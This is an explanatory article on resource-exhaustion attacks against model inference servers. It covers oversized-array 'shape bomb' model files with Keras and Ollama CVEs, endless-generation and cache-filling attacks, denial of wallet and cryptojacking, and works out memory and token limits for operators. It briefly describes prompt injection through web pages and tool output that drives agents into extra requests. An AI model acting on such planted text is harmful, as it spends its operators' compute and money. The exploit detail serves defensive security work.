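# Resource-exhaustion attacks on model inference: cryptomining on GPUs, memory exhaustion during loading, and unbounded generation

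## What an inference server spends, and how it can be made to overspend

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a computer use up a limited resource, such as memory, processor time or its owner's budget, until the service slows down, stops, or costs more than the owner can pay. Such attacks are much older than machine learning, but servers that run AI models are unusually vulnerable to them because each answer takes a lot of computation, and nobody can know exactly how much in advance. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, while training is the earlier stage in which developers produce the model. An attacker can overload an inference server by supplying a model file that needs more memory than the machine has, by getting the model to generate text without end, or by running an unauthorized program, typically a cryptocurrency miner, on the server's graphics processors.

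### From model file to finished answer

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* on a server that makes a convenient example. It has one Nvidia L40S, a graphics processor (GPU) with 48 GB of its own memory, and runs Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about eight billion parameters. The model runs on vLLM, an inference engine. Inference engines, which also include Ollama and llama.cpp, are programs that load a model and serve requests.

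The engine has to load the model before the first request arrives. A model file consists almost entirely of weights, the numbers that training produced, stored in large arrays. It also lists each array's name, dimensions and number type. The engine reads this list, sets aside enough memory, and copies the weights from disk to host memory (the server's ordinary RAM), then to GPU memory (the separate memory on the graphics processor). Loaders use different amounts of host memory because some read the whole file first, while others let the operating system fetch pieces during copying. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-8B fills about 16 GB of GPU memory. Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90 per cent of the card's memory, about 43 GB, which left more than half of that share for answering requests.

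The engine first breaks the text of a request into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The model then processes the whole prompt in a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and every new token becomes part of the input for the next. To avoid repeating the computation for all earlier tokens at each step, the engine keeps their intermediate results in GPU memory, in the key-value cache. The cache holds data for every token of the prompt and of the unfinished answer, so it grows as the answer gets longer.

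Decoding ends when the model produces the end token, a special token that closes its answer, or when it reaches a length limit. That limit may be a token cap, which limits the number of tokens in one answer, or the model's context window, which is the maximum combined length of prompt and answer. The engine then frees the request's part of the cache, but the weights stay in GPU memory until the engine unloads the model or the engine's process ends.

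A GPU that handled one request at a time would waste much of its capacity, so inference engines serve several at once in a batch. In static batching, the older method, all requests in a batch start and finish together, so a user with a short question waits for the longest answer in the group. vLLM and other current engines use continuous batching, in which, after every decoding step, a scheduler gives any free place in the batch to the next request in the queue. The batch in Wang and colleagues' experiment had 16 places. When the key-value cache has filled the available memory, the scheduler either holds back new requests or preempts (suspends) a running one. The engine moves the suspended request's cache to host memory, or discards it and recomputes it later.

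### What access each attack needs

A model file can exhaust a server's memory before any user sends a request. Array dimensions take only a few bytes to write, so a file of a few hundred bytes can declare an array of one million by one million four-byte numbers, which would occupy 4 TB. A naive loader that allocates memory from the declared dimensions alone runs out before it reads any weights. Such a file is called a shape bomb. The attacker only needs to get the file to the loader. Services that run customers' models accept files from strangers by design, and on other servers the attack can succeed if an operator downloads the wrong model from a public repository.

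An attacker can keep a generation going with nothing more than permission to send requests. In *ThinkTrap* (2025), a study of prompts that induce endless reasoning, the attacker has only the public interface of a commercial service and cannot see the model's parameters or confidence scores. The researchers point out that a limit such as ten requests a minute does not stop slow, steady querying. An outsider can also estimate how full the server's memory is. Each decoding step reads the whole key-value cache of all running requests, so the pauses between tokens lengthen as memory fills. Wang and colleagues trained a small statistical model to estimate memory use from the pauses in the answers the attacker received.

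Some attackers do not need an account, because they can plant text that the model will read on someone else's behalf. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, describes such a case in *LLM04*, an entry on large language models (LLMs). A tool built on a model collects information for a harmless query and reads text on a web page that causes it to make many more page requests. Agents, programs in which a model calls tools over many steps, give attackers more opportunities to do this. The attacks on agents that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested in *Persistent Billable State* required control of what one remote tool returns, but not the victim's credentials or the ability to run code on the victim's machine.

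Mining requires running code on the server. A miner performs long series of calculations that a cryptocurrency network pays for. GPUs suit many of these calculations, as they suit models, because they do many simple operations in parallel. Mining on someone else's computer without permission is called cryptojacking. The attacker keeps the proceeds while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The miner competes with the inference engine for the processor and takes some GPU memory. To get it running, an attacker may exploit a flaw in the engine, log in with stolen credentials, or submit a file in a format that can execute code when loaded.

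An attacker with stolen credentials can also remove the limits meant to contain the other attacks. OWASP cites an incident at Sourcegraph, a code-search company, in which an intruder used a leaked administrator token to change the API's rate limits.

### Why a short request can cause a long computation

Operators of many computer services can estimate the work from the request. Fetching a stored page, for example, takes about the same work each time. With a language model, the length of the question is a poor guide to the work, because every output token requires a full forward pass, one run through the entire network. According to *ThinkTrap*, computation, memory use and delay therefore grow roughly in line with the length of the answer.

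Wang and colleagues use example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 50-token question with a 100-token answer costs less than two hundredths of a cent. If the same question produces 65,000 output tokens, the limit they give for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, it costs almost ten cents, more than 550 times as much.

The sender does not choose the length of the answer in advance, and an innocent sender may have no idea how long it will be. Unless there is a cap, the model generates text until it produces its end token, and when that happens depends on its own output at each step. Answer lengths are even harder to predict for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites findings that such models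 may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2+3. The operator cannot predict the length either, because the engine can count the prompt's tokens when a request arrives but has only an upper limit for the answer, if anyone has set one.

An attacker exploits this gap, since a prompt that takes almost no effort to send can commit the server to thousands of forward passes. The gap narrows where senders pay per token, because the attacker's bill grows too. It is widest on free services, on internal servers without accounts, and wherever planted text makes a legitimate user's request use the extra compute.

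### Outage, slower service and denial of wallet

Overload can cause an outage, slow the service for other users, or increase the operator's bill. Running out of memory usually causes an outage. When host memory runs out on Linux, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process, which may be the engine or another program on the same machine. A failed GPU memory allocation can also crash the engine. Every user then loses service until the engine restarts, and if a shape bomb caused the crash, loading the same file again causes the same crash.

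Slowing other people's requests with long answers is harder than much of the research on such attacks assumed. Wang and colleagues made between half and three quarters of the requests on their test server malicious, using LoopLLM, an attack that drives a model into repetition. Normal users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token of their answers, and each later token took about 5 milliseconds, or 7 per cent, longer. Earlier papers had reported seven- to tenfold increases in delay. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to continuous batching, in which an endless answer occupies one place in the batch while short requests pass through the others. They also derive a limit on the added delay. As long as memory is free and the server is not close to full load, an endless request adds to another user's expected wait at most its own prefill time divided by the number of places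 in the batch, however long its answer is.

Wang and colleagues went on to design an attack that first fills the key-value cache and then adds just enough load to keep the scheduler preempting requests. vLLM serves its queue in order of arrival, so a large request that does not fit blocks smaller ones behind it that would. Restoring a suspended request also takes extra work, and the longer the request had run, the more work it takes. The attack increased the wait for a first token to between 75 and 742 times its normal length. Wang and colleagues measured this themselves on test installations of vLLM, and a large service that spreads its traffic over many GPUs would presumably be harder to fill. Still, the two results together suggest that an operator should worry less about the length of any single answer than about the total memory held by all unfinished answers.

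A denial-of-wallet attack drives up a service's bill while leaving the service running. The idea comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a customer's code on demand, adds machines as traffic grows and charges for the running time. In *Denial of Wallet* (2021), Kelly, Glavin and Barrett defined the attack as the deliberate, mass and continual triggering of such code until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. They knew of no publicly recorded case at the time. Conventional monitoring can easily miss the attack because nothing breaks, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025). Kelly and colleagues suggested that an attacker might "leech" on a service for a long time, keeping the rate low enough for the traffic to pass for that of real customers.

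Whether a model service is vulnerable to denial of wallet depends on how its owner pays for computing. An owner who buys tokens from another company, or rents GPUs that scale with demand, gets a larger bill. On a fixed number of owned machines, the same requests mostly slow the service. Kelly and colleagues observed that timeouts and throttling shift the attack from the victim's finances back to the service's availability. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for agents: an attack can keep adding costs if the session has no budget, or use up the budget and interrupt the user's task if it has one. An operator who sets a spending cap therefore has to decide in advance what the service does when spending reaches it.

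Ordinary use can also cause all of these failures. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the January 2025 launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example, saying that massive traffic and long reasoning that took more computation than expected saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service. The survey's only reference for this is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the explanation is thinly supported, although the mechanism is plausible. A popular launch, a badly written script that repeats its requests, and a deliberate flood all fill the same queue and memory, so a limit that works only on traffic identified as hostile will not help with the first two.

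### How the risk is classified

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for LLM applications originally included "Model Denial of Service", the LLM04 entry mentioned earlier. It described an attacker whose interactions consume an exceptionally high amount of resources, which degrades service for everyone and can lead to high costs. For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) replaced it with "Unbounded Consumption" to include resource management and unexpected costs. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. It lists denial of wallet as a separate example, and it also includes copying a model by querying it on a large scale, which makes the entry broader than resource exhaustion. Its recommendations include limits on input size, per-user quotas, restrictions on queued actions, and timeouts, which end a job at a deadline whether or not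 it has finished.

In the August 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation at negligible expense, and calls for controls that count tokens and money as well as requests. The higher rank is weak evidence that such attacks have become more common, because practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking. The rest came from 7,714 recorded incidents, a source introduced for this edition.

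The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware faults that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, has an older and more general description. Its entry *CWE-770*, "Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling", covers any product that allocates a reusable resource for someone without restricting the size or number of the allocations. One of its examples is close to a shape bomb. A program reads a message's length from the message itself, checks only that the length is greater than zero, and allocates that much memory. The remedy is to check the length against a maximum as well. The catalogue has a narrower entry for this fault, CWE-789, "Memory Allocation with Excessive Size Value".

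OWASP's LLM10:2025 (Unbounded Consumption) fits endless generation well. A shape bomb takes effect before any user has run an inference, so CWE-770 describes it better. A miner fits neither, because it does not use the model and the fault lies in whatever allowed foreign code to run. An operator who works only from the OWASP entry will find a good list of request limits but much less about loading files or keeping other programs off the GPU.

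## Working out a budget of memory, tokens and time

An operator can work out the limits for an inference server from four figures: the GPU memory left after loading the weights, the memory each token takes, the model's generation speed, and the price of compute. Memory comes first because it determines how many requests can run at once and how long each can get.

### The cache formula

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention mechanism relates the new token to all earlier ones. To do this it needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which it uses to work out how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the token's information. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, so the cache memory for one token is:

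bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. All of these figures except the last appear in the model's configuration file. In many recent models, several attention heads share one key-value head, so an operator who mistakenly enters the number of attention heads will overestimate the cache, often fourfold.

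For a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, the formula gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, of cache per token. A page of 500 English words is roughly 670 tokens, so it needs nearly 90 MB of cache.

Engines can also store the cache at lower precision. According to Ollama's documentation, 8-bit numbers halve the memory, usually with no noticeable loss of quality, while 4-bit numbers cut it to a quarter but reduce quality more, especially in long contexts. The formula assumes that every layer keeps data for the whole text. Some models keep only a recent window in certain layers, and for those it is safer to use the token capacity that vLLM computes at startup.

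### From GPU memory to tokens

Suppose this model runs on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the engine may use 90 per cent of it, or 72 GB. The weights take 16 GB, like those of Qwen3-8B, which leaves 56 GB for the cache. At 128 KiB a token, the cache can hold about 427,000 tokens.

The server could hold about 427 conversations of 1,000 tokens, or three of 131,072 tokens, a common context window for models of this size. Each of the three long conversations would take up about 17 GB, more than the model itself. If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, one answer of 131,072 tokens takes about 44 minutes.

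The figure of 427,000 is slightly too high, because the engine's share of memory also has to hold activations, the temporary results of each forward pass. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for a commercial edition of the engine, includes activations with the weights and the cache in that share, and gives 0.9 as the default. Current versions of vLLM use 0.92 by default, except on most Nvidia and AMD cards, where the default is the entire GPU. On those cards, the engine measures the free memory after a warm-up run and sizes the cache to fit. Using the entire example GPU could raise the capacity to at most 488,000 tokens. vLLM's developers advise setting a lower share if other programs use the same GPU, including programs that start later. The setting applies to each copy of the engine separately and does not account for a second copy on the same card.

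### What happens when the cache is full

Before vLLM admits a request, its scheduler checks that the whole prompt fits in the free cache. It cannot check this for the answer, so the cache can still fill up after admission. The scheduler's fallback limit is 128 simultaneous requests. On the example server, 128 requests fill the cache once they average about 3,300 tokens each. If they began with very short prompts and each received 50 tokens a second, the cache would fill in a little over a minute.

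New requests then wait in a queue, in order of arrival unless the operator chooses another policy. Their senders receive no output until a place and enough memory become free. In each step, vLLM continues answers already in progress first and uses the remaining capacity for new prompts, so people already receiving text are the last to notice the congestion.

If a running request needs more cache and none is free, vLLM preempts a request and, by default in current versions, recomputes its cache later. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, this has less overhead in the present design than moving the data to host memory and back. The user sees the text pause partway through, and the GPU repeats work, which leaves less capacity for everyone else. vLLM logs a warning and counts these events, and a rising count is good evidence that the operator's memory budget is wrong. The documentation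 recommends giving the cache more memory, running fewer requests at once, or spreading the model over more GPUs.

An operator can keep part of the cache free when admitting requests, so that running answers have room to grow. vLLM has a setting for this reserve, but it is off by default. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, a system that keeps evicted cache data in host memory, on disk or on other machines, and reloads it instead of computing it again. Any limit that the operating system places on the engine's memory then has to leave room for the buffer in host memory.

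The remaining option is to refuse requests. vLLM's queue has no maximum length unless the operator sets one. Once a queue with a maximum is full, vLLM rejects further requests with HTTP error 503 (service unavailable). Ollama queues up to 512 requests by default, but it processes only one at a time for each model unless the operator raises that number. If every request took 80 seconds, the last person in a full queue would wait more than 11 hours, so a queue limit helps little unless it suits the server's speed. Ollama's memory use is easier to predict than vLLM's because it grows with the number of parallel requests multiplied by the context length. At the documented default context of 4,096 tokens, each parallel request to the example model would add 512 MiB.

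### Deriving the limits

The table applies this arithmetic to a chat service with 500 users on the example server. On an ordinary day each user asks 20 questions, and a typical question and its answer are 500 tokens each. The dollar amounts use Wang and colleagues' example prices ($0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens). An operator would replace these assumptions with measurements.

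| Limit | Calculation | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum input | Longest prompt the service is meant to handle | 8,000 tokens |
| Token cap | Longest answer the service is meant to give | 4,000 tokens |
| Simultaneous requests | 90% of 427,000 tokens ÷ (8,000 + 4,000) | 32 |
| Requests running or waiting | 32 running + 32 waiting | 64 |
| Deadline | 80 s of waiting + 80 s of writing + 20 s to spare | 3 minutes |
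| Quota per user | 25 full-size requests at 1 cent each | $0.25 a day, two requests at a time |
| Daily spending limit | 3 × an ordinary day's $10 | $30 |

**Maximum input.** A prompt of 100,000 tokens would take as much cache as eight full-size requests under these limits, and the engine would have to process all of it before producing any output. A tight limit mainly hurts people who paste in contracts or source code. It also affects long conversations, since a chat program normally sends the whole history with each message. If each question and answer takes 1,000 tokens, a conversation reaches 8,000 tokens after eight exchanges, and the program then has to shorten the history or ask the user to start again.

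vLLM's own length setting is no substitute for this limit. As Red Hat's manual explains, it covers the prompt and the answer together, and if the operator leaves it unset the engine takes the model's full context window. With a combined maximum of 12,000 tokens, a prompt of 11,900 would get through and leave 100 tokens for the answer. The input therefore needs a separate check before it reaches the engine.

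A token cap in vLLM's generation settings applies to every request on the server. If the cap is too low, it cuts answers off partway through, and users often ask again. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, an answer that needs 4,500 then uses 8,000 or more, so a slightly low cap can increase the load it was meant to reduce. The problem is worst for reasoning models, because their intermediate steps count towards the cap, and a user may wait for 4,000 tokens of reasoning and never see the answer. Doubling the cap to 8,000 tokens would reduce the number of simultaneous requests from 32 to 24 and allow a single answer to run for 160 seconds.

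**Simultaneous requests.** With a limit of 32 simultaneous requests, the cache cannot run out even if every user sends the longest permitted prompt and receives the longest permitted answer. The remaining tenth of the cache covers activations and rounding, since vLLM allocates memory in blocks of 64 tokens. But 32 ordinary requests of 1,000 tokens each fill less than 8 per cent of the cache, so at busy times people would queue for a GPU with plenty of free memory. An operator who trusts the users could allow 128 requests at once, which would need 3.6 times the available cache in the worst case but only about 30 per cent of it in ordinary use.

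Computing speed also limits how many requests a server can usefully process at once. *Concurrency tuning*, from the cloud provider Vultr, reports tests with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 512. Total throughput stopped growing at about 64 simultaneous requests in one set-up with a single GPU, and at about 512 in another with two. Beyond that point, each additional request slows the others without increasing the server's output. The limit varies so much with the model and hardware that an operator needs to measure it on the actual server.

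A full-size answer takes 80 seconds at 50 tokens a second, so if all 32 places have just filled with such answers, people in a queue of 32 wait up to 80 seconds. vLLM's limit counts running and waiting requests together, so a queue of this size needs a limit of 64. A shorter queue would turn people away during a brief rush that might clear in seconds, and a much longer one would keep the GPU working for people who had already given up.

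vLLM can also limit the number of prompt tokens awaiting processing. Its documentation derives the value by multiplying the longest acceptable wait for a first token by the speed at which the server reads prompts. If the server reads 10,000 tokens a second and users should wait no more than four seconds, the limit is 40,000 tokens, or five prompts of the maximum size. The count is deliberately cautious: a half-processed prompt still counts at its full length, so the engine refuses some requests that it could have served in time.

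The three-minute deadline runs from the moment a request arrives. The token cap limits the work in one answer, but only a deadline limits the time, which grows when the server slows down. At 30 tokens a second, a full-size answer takes 133 seconds instead of 80, and after an 80-second wait it would miss the deadline. A tight deadline therefore cuts off honest users mostly when the server is busy, after it has already done work on their answers. An operator can reduce this waste by dropping requests that have waited too long before computation on them begins.

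**Quota per user.** At the example prices, a full-size request costs one cent, 0.4 cents for the prompt and 0.6 for the answer. A quota of 25 cents a day allows 25 such requests, or more than 1,400 short questions of 50 tokens with answers of 100. A limit on the number of requests would not suit both kinds of user, because 25 a day would be far too few for short questions, and 1,400 would let one person use $14 of computing a day on full-size requests.

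If an attacker sends short prompts whose answers always run to the token cap, the quota allows about 41 answers, enough to occupy one place in the batch for 55 minutes or two places for half as long. Sixteen such accounts could fill all 32 places for about 27 minutes, but filling them all day would take more than 800. The quota therefore protects better against a large bill than against a short disruption. The token cap limits the damage during such a disruption, because a place becomes free within 80 seconds, whereas an uncapped answer could hold it for 44 minutes.

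A tight quota is most likely to limit the most committed users and groups that share one account, such as an office whose staff all use the same key. Raising quotas for known customers helps, but each exception also increases how much a thief could use with a stolen key.

**Daily spending limit.** An ordinary day costs $10, since 500 users each ask 20 questions at a tenth of a cent per question. If every user exhausted the quota, the day would cost $125. The $30 limit leaves room for a day three times as busy as usual, but an attacker with 120 accounts could reach it, and so could new users arriving after a press report.

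OWASP recommends that services degrade gracefully under load, so that they keep working in part instead of failing completely. An operator could apply this to spending by setting an alert at $15, lowering the token cap from 4,000 to 1,000 at $20, and refusing free requests at $25, which leaves the last $5 for paying customers. The operator also has to count tokens as the server produces them, because a cloud provider's bill may arrive hours after the money is spent.

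An operator who rents GPUs can limit spending by capping the number of machines. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so at an assumed $3 an hour one machine costs $72 a day, and a cap of two keeps the bill to $144 a day however many requests arrive. If traffic exceeds what two machines can handle, legitimate users wait in the queue or receive errors. On a server the operator owns, the daily limit mainly divides capacity among users.

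## Loading a model file without running out of memory

Request limits protect a server only after it has loaded its model. On most inference servers, loading the model takes more memory than anything else, and the loader uses numbers that someone else wrote into the file to decide how much to allocate.

### How a small file leads to a large allocation

A shape bomb works because a naive loader requests memory for each array before checking that the file contains the weights. The loader calculates the size from the header, the part of the file that lists the arrays. For example, it requests 32 MiB for an array of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers.

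A header also holds text, such as the names of the arrays and the model's vocabulary. Many formats store a piece of text as its length followed by its characters, and a list as the number of items followed by the items. A loader that reserves space based on these lengths and counts can run out of memory before it reaches the first weight.

The simplest defence is to compare the declared size with the length of the file, which the operating system can report without opening the file. A 1 KB file cannot contain 32 MiB of uncompressed weights. This comparison is less reliable for formats that allow compression.

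### What each format declares

Keras, a library for building and training neural networks, saves a model as a .keras file. This is a zip archive with a description of the model's layers and a separate file of weights in HDF5, a general format for scientific data. HDF5 can divide an array into chunks, compress each chunk, and leave out chunks that were never written. When a program reads a missing chunk, HDF5 supplies a fill value, usually zero. This saves space when arrays are mostly empty, but it also means that a valid file can be far smaller than the arrays it declares. A loader therefore cannot tell from the file's length alone whether a declared size is false.

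A file in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, begins with settings and vocabulary, followed by a list of arrays and then the raw weights. Each entry in the list gives the array's name, number of dimensions, size in each dimension, number type and position in the file. The weights often have reduced precision, such as four bits each, but the format does not compress them further, so a loader can use the dimensions and number type to calculate exactly how many bytes each array should occupy.

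A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format starts with an eight-byte number giving the length of the header. The header lists each array's type and shape, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The standard safetensors library checks that the size implied by the type and shape matches the size implied by the positions. It also requires the arrays to cover the data section without gaps or overlaps, and refuses headers longer than 100 MB. A shape bomb fails these checks before the library allocates memory for any weights.

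Programs that read safetensors files with their own code can lose this protection. *ollama qwen3next converter unbounded allocation PoC (source-verified)*, an individual's report on Hugging Face, describes this happening in Ollama's code for importing one family of models. The code read the eight-byte length and reserved a buffer of that size with no upper limit.

PyTorch saves weights in a zip archive that contains the raw data and a pickle, which is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Both the pickle and the zip archive's directory list the sizes. A checking program should read them from the zip directory, because unrestricted pickle instructions can also run code (see "Keeping cryptominers off the GPUs"). PyTorch normally stores weights uncompressed, so the program can reasonably refuse an archive with compressed weights.

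| Format | Where the sizes are | Can a valid file be much smaller than its arrays? | What the loader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDF5 in .keras files | Shape and type of each array | Yes, through compression and missing chunks | Recent Keras versions compare large arrays with their stored size |
| GGUF | Text lengths, list counts, dimensions, positions | No | llama.cpp compares each read with the bytes left in the file; Ollama omitted this on several paths |
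| safetensors | Header length, shapes, start and end positions | No | The standard library compares shapes, positions and file length |
| Zipped PyTorch files | Pickle instructions and zip directory | Only if someone has compressed the archive | PyTorch checks that each array fits inside its stored data |

### Keras: the same fault on two code paths

The first Keras vulnerability, CVE-2026-0897, became public in January 2026. KerasFileEditor, a tool for inspecting and changing saved models, read each HDF5 array into memory in full without checking its shape. A fuller account appeared in May in OSV's *GHSA-mgx6-5cf9-rr43* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

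The example in the advisory is an array of 50,000,000 by 50,000,000 four-byte numbers, which would take up 10 million GB (8.88 PiB in the advisory). The advisory gives the file size as 31 KB in one place and 100 to 400 KB in another. Even at 400 KB, the array's declared size is about 25 billion times the size of the file.

The advisory's account of the damage is also inconsistent. It gives the expected result as an ordinary Python memory error, which a program can catch. But it also describes a demonstration on Google Colab, a hosted service for running Python, in which loading a malicious file used up all the system's memory and repeatedly ended the session. After a few attempts, the tester's remaining compute allowance fell from 83 hours to 4. A request for 8.88 PiB would not have filled the memory, because no ordinary machine could grant it. The demonstration file probably declared a much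 smaller array, since the advisory adds that larger payloads would exhaust real production systems.

Keras's developers fixed KerasFileEditor in version 3.13.2. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, describe the editor's new checks on HDF5 metadata, including one for dimensions whose product overflows. The release also blocked links from a weights file to data in other files.

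Sources differ on which version was the first safe one. *CVE-2026-0897* (2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists 3.0.0 through 3.13.0 as affected, which would make 3.13.1 safe. The advisory lists 3.13.1 as affected and gives 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 as the fixed versions. The advisory is more convincing because the release notes for 3.13.2 announce the fix.

Most programs load a Keras model with the load_model function rather than the editor, and load_model read HDF5 arrays through a different part of the library. That part had the same flaw, which became public on 10 August 2026 as CVE-2026-12570. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026), the flaw bypassed the earlier fix, and a malicious file could make the process run out of memory and end with exit code 137. The function for loading weights on their own was also vulnerable, according to *keras@3.12.4*,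 a page on that Keras version by the security vendor Snyk.

The fixed version is again uncertain. The OSV entry's description lists every version through 3.15.0 as affected, but the same entry gives 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed, and its list of affected versions ends at 3.14.0. Snyk also gives 3.15.0 as the fix, so the description most likely should have read "before 3.15.0". It is unclear whether 3.12.3 fixed the older 3.12 series, because Snyk lists 3.12.4 as vulnerable. However, Snyk's range covers everything below 3.15.0, so it may miss a fix that the developers also applied to that series. Upgrading to 3.15.0 or later avoids the question.

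Even Keras 3.15.0 accepts some false array sizes. *hdf5poc*, an unreviewed test by an individual, pixelated404, reports that the new check rejects an array only if its declared size exceeds 4 GiB and is more than 1,000 times its stored size. Keras allocates memory for an array that passes this check before finding out whether its shape fits the model. Some tolerance is reasonable because a legitimate array full of zeros compresses extremely well. But a program with 2 GB of memory can run out well below the 4 GiB threshold, and the 1,000-fold rule allows a file with 64 MB of stored data to expand to 64 GB. The check does not depend on how much memory the machine has, so the operator needs a separate limit.

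### Ollama: crashes from files under 1 KB

Ollama can receive a GGUF file over the network and create a model from it, so an attacker who can reach its API does not need the operator to download anything. OSV's *CVE-2025-0315* (2025) reports that, in versions up to 0.3.14, a user could upload a specially made file that causes the server to allocate unlimited memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-0315* rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists no workaround that meets the company's criteria. Neither entry names a fixed version.

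Two related flaws in Ollama 0.12.10 became public in January 2026. In one, the code for an old version of GGUF used a text length from the file without checking it, according to *CVE-2025-66960* (2026). The other let a malformed file crash the whole service, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-66959*.

CVE-2026-65315, from July 2026, involved the same missing check in several places. VulnCheck, the security company that registered it, described the flaw in *Ollama Remote Denial of Service via Attacker-Controlled Allocation in GGUF Metadata Parser* (2026). Ollama's parser, the code that reads the header, allocated memory according to text lengths, dimension counts and list counts without comparing them with the number of bytes left in the file. A file of less than 1 KB could crash the server. IONIX, another security vendor, puts the minimum at 32 to 40 bytes in its analysis, *CVE-2026-65315*.

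IONIX gives the number of dimensions as an example. A weight array normally has one or two dimensions, but the field that stores this number is 32 bits long and can hold values up to about 4.3 billion. Ollama reserved eight bytes for each declared dimension, so the maximum value would make it reserve about 34 GB. A separate limit on the length of lists did not apply to this field, and the parser turned that limit off altogether when Ollama created a new model.

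The result was worse than in the Keras editor because Ollama's server is written in Go. The code that handles web requests can recover from most errors that a single request causes, but Go ends the whole process when a memory allocation fails. Other impossible lengths caused an error that Go programs can normally catch, but it occurred in a background task outside the recovery code. In both cases, the service went down for every user until something restarted Ollama.

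A server's exposure depends on who can connect to it. An ordinary Ollama installation listens by default on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-7482*. Ollama's official container image listens on all addresses, which IONIX gives as the default for Ollama in general. The API has no built-in login in either case. An attacker can also put the file in a model registry, an online store of models, and wait for someone to have Ollama fetch it. As of 22 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation. IONIX refers to "ongoing exploitation attempts" but describes none.

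IONIX dates the fix to 6 July 2026, about two weeks before the vulnerability became public. It is less clear which release first included it. NewReleases reproduces the list of changes for 0.31.2-rc0, a test version from about the same time, and the list does not include the fix. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.40.17 in November, so a current release should include the fix.

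A missing length check can also expose private data. Mondoo describes such a flaw in Ollama before 0.17.1, which occurred when the server converted a model to lower precision. If the header declared an array larger than the file, the server read past the end of the file's memory and copied what it found there into the new model. This data could include access keys and other users' conversations, according to Mondoo. An attacker could then have Ollama upload the new model to a registry they controlled.

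llama.cpp avoided this particular flaw with a simple rule, according to *Bleeding Llama*, a blog post that compares the two programs. Its GGUF reader starts with the file's real length, subtracts the size of each read, and refuses any read larger than what remains. Ollama's developers had rewritten the loader in Go without that rule.

### Why a smaller false size can do more damage

The Keras editor could fail with an error while the process running load_model was killed because of how Linux allocates memory. When a program asks for memory, the kernel usually grants a range of addresses without assigning physical memory to it. It assigns physical memory in small pages, typically 4 KiB each, when the program first writes to them. Many programs ask for more memory than they use, so the kernel can safely grant more in total than the machine has, which is called overcommitment.

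The Linux kernel documentation's *Overcommit Accounting* describes three settings for handling memory requests. The default refuses only obvious overcommitments, which in recent kernels means a single request larger than all RAM plus swap space (disk space that the kernel uses as overflow for memory). Another grants nearly every request. The strict setting caps the total memory that all programs can reserve at the swap space plus a share of RAM, which is half by default.

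Suppose a server has 64 GB of RAM and no swap, and its programs are already using 20 GB. A request for 8.88 PiB fails immediately under the default setting, and Python raises a memory error. The request would fail even under the most permissive setting, because an ordinary 64-bit processor gives each program only 128 TiB of addresses. The loader can then report the file as invalid and continue with the next one.

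If a file declares 50 GB on the same server, the kernel grants the request because it is smaller than the total RAM. HDF5 then writes fill values for the missing data, which uses up the available physical memory after roughly 44 GB. Python cannot raise a memory error at that point because the kernel has already granted the request, so the out-of-memory killer ends a process to free memory. It chooses mainly by how much memory each process uses, with an adjustment that the operator can set. Here it would probably end the loader, but it could end an inference engine that held more host memory.

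The Linux out-of-memory killer ends a process with signal 9, which a program cannot catch, so the process stops without cleaning up or writing a last log message. Linux shells and container tools add 128 to the signal number and report exit code 137, while Python's `subprocess` module reports −9. Neither code proves that memory ran out, because an administrator or a container system can also send signal 9, for example when a program takes too long to stop. The kernel log records each process that the out-of-memory killer ends, so it can be used to confirm the cause.

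On a machine with 16 GB of RAM and no swap, the kernel refuses Ollama's request for the 34 GB that the false dimension count calls for, and Go ends the server. With 64 GB of RAM, the kernel would probably grant the request without assigning physical memory, and the parser would reach the end of the file and return an ordinary error. Go normally exits with code 2 after a refusal, so a monitoring system that looks only for exit code 137 would miss the crash.

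On the server with 64 GB of RAM, the strict setting limits the total memory that programs can reserve to 32 GB, so the 50 GB request fails before memory fills up. But legitimate programs that reserve far more memory than they use also start to fail, so the setting makes more sense on a separate machine that only checks files than on the inference server.

On most servers, the Nvidia driver normally assigns GPU memory when a program requests it, so an oversized request causes an error in that program rather than triggering the Linux out-of-memory killer.

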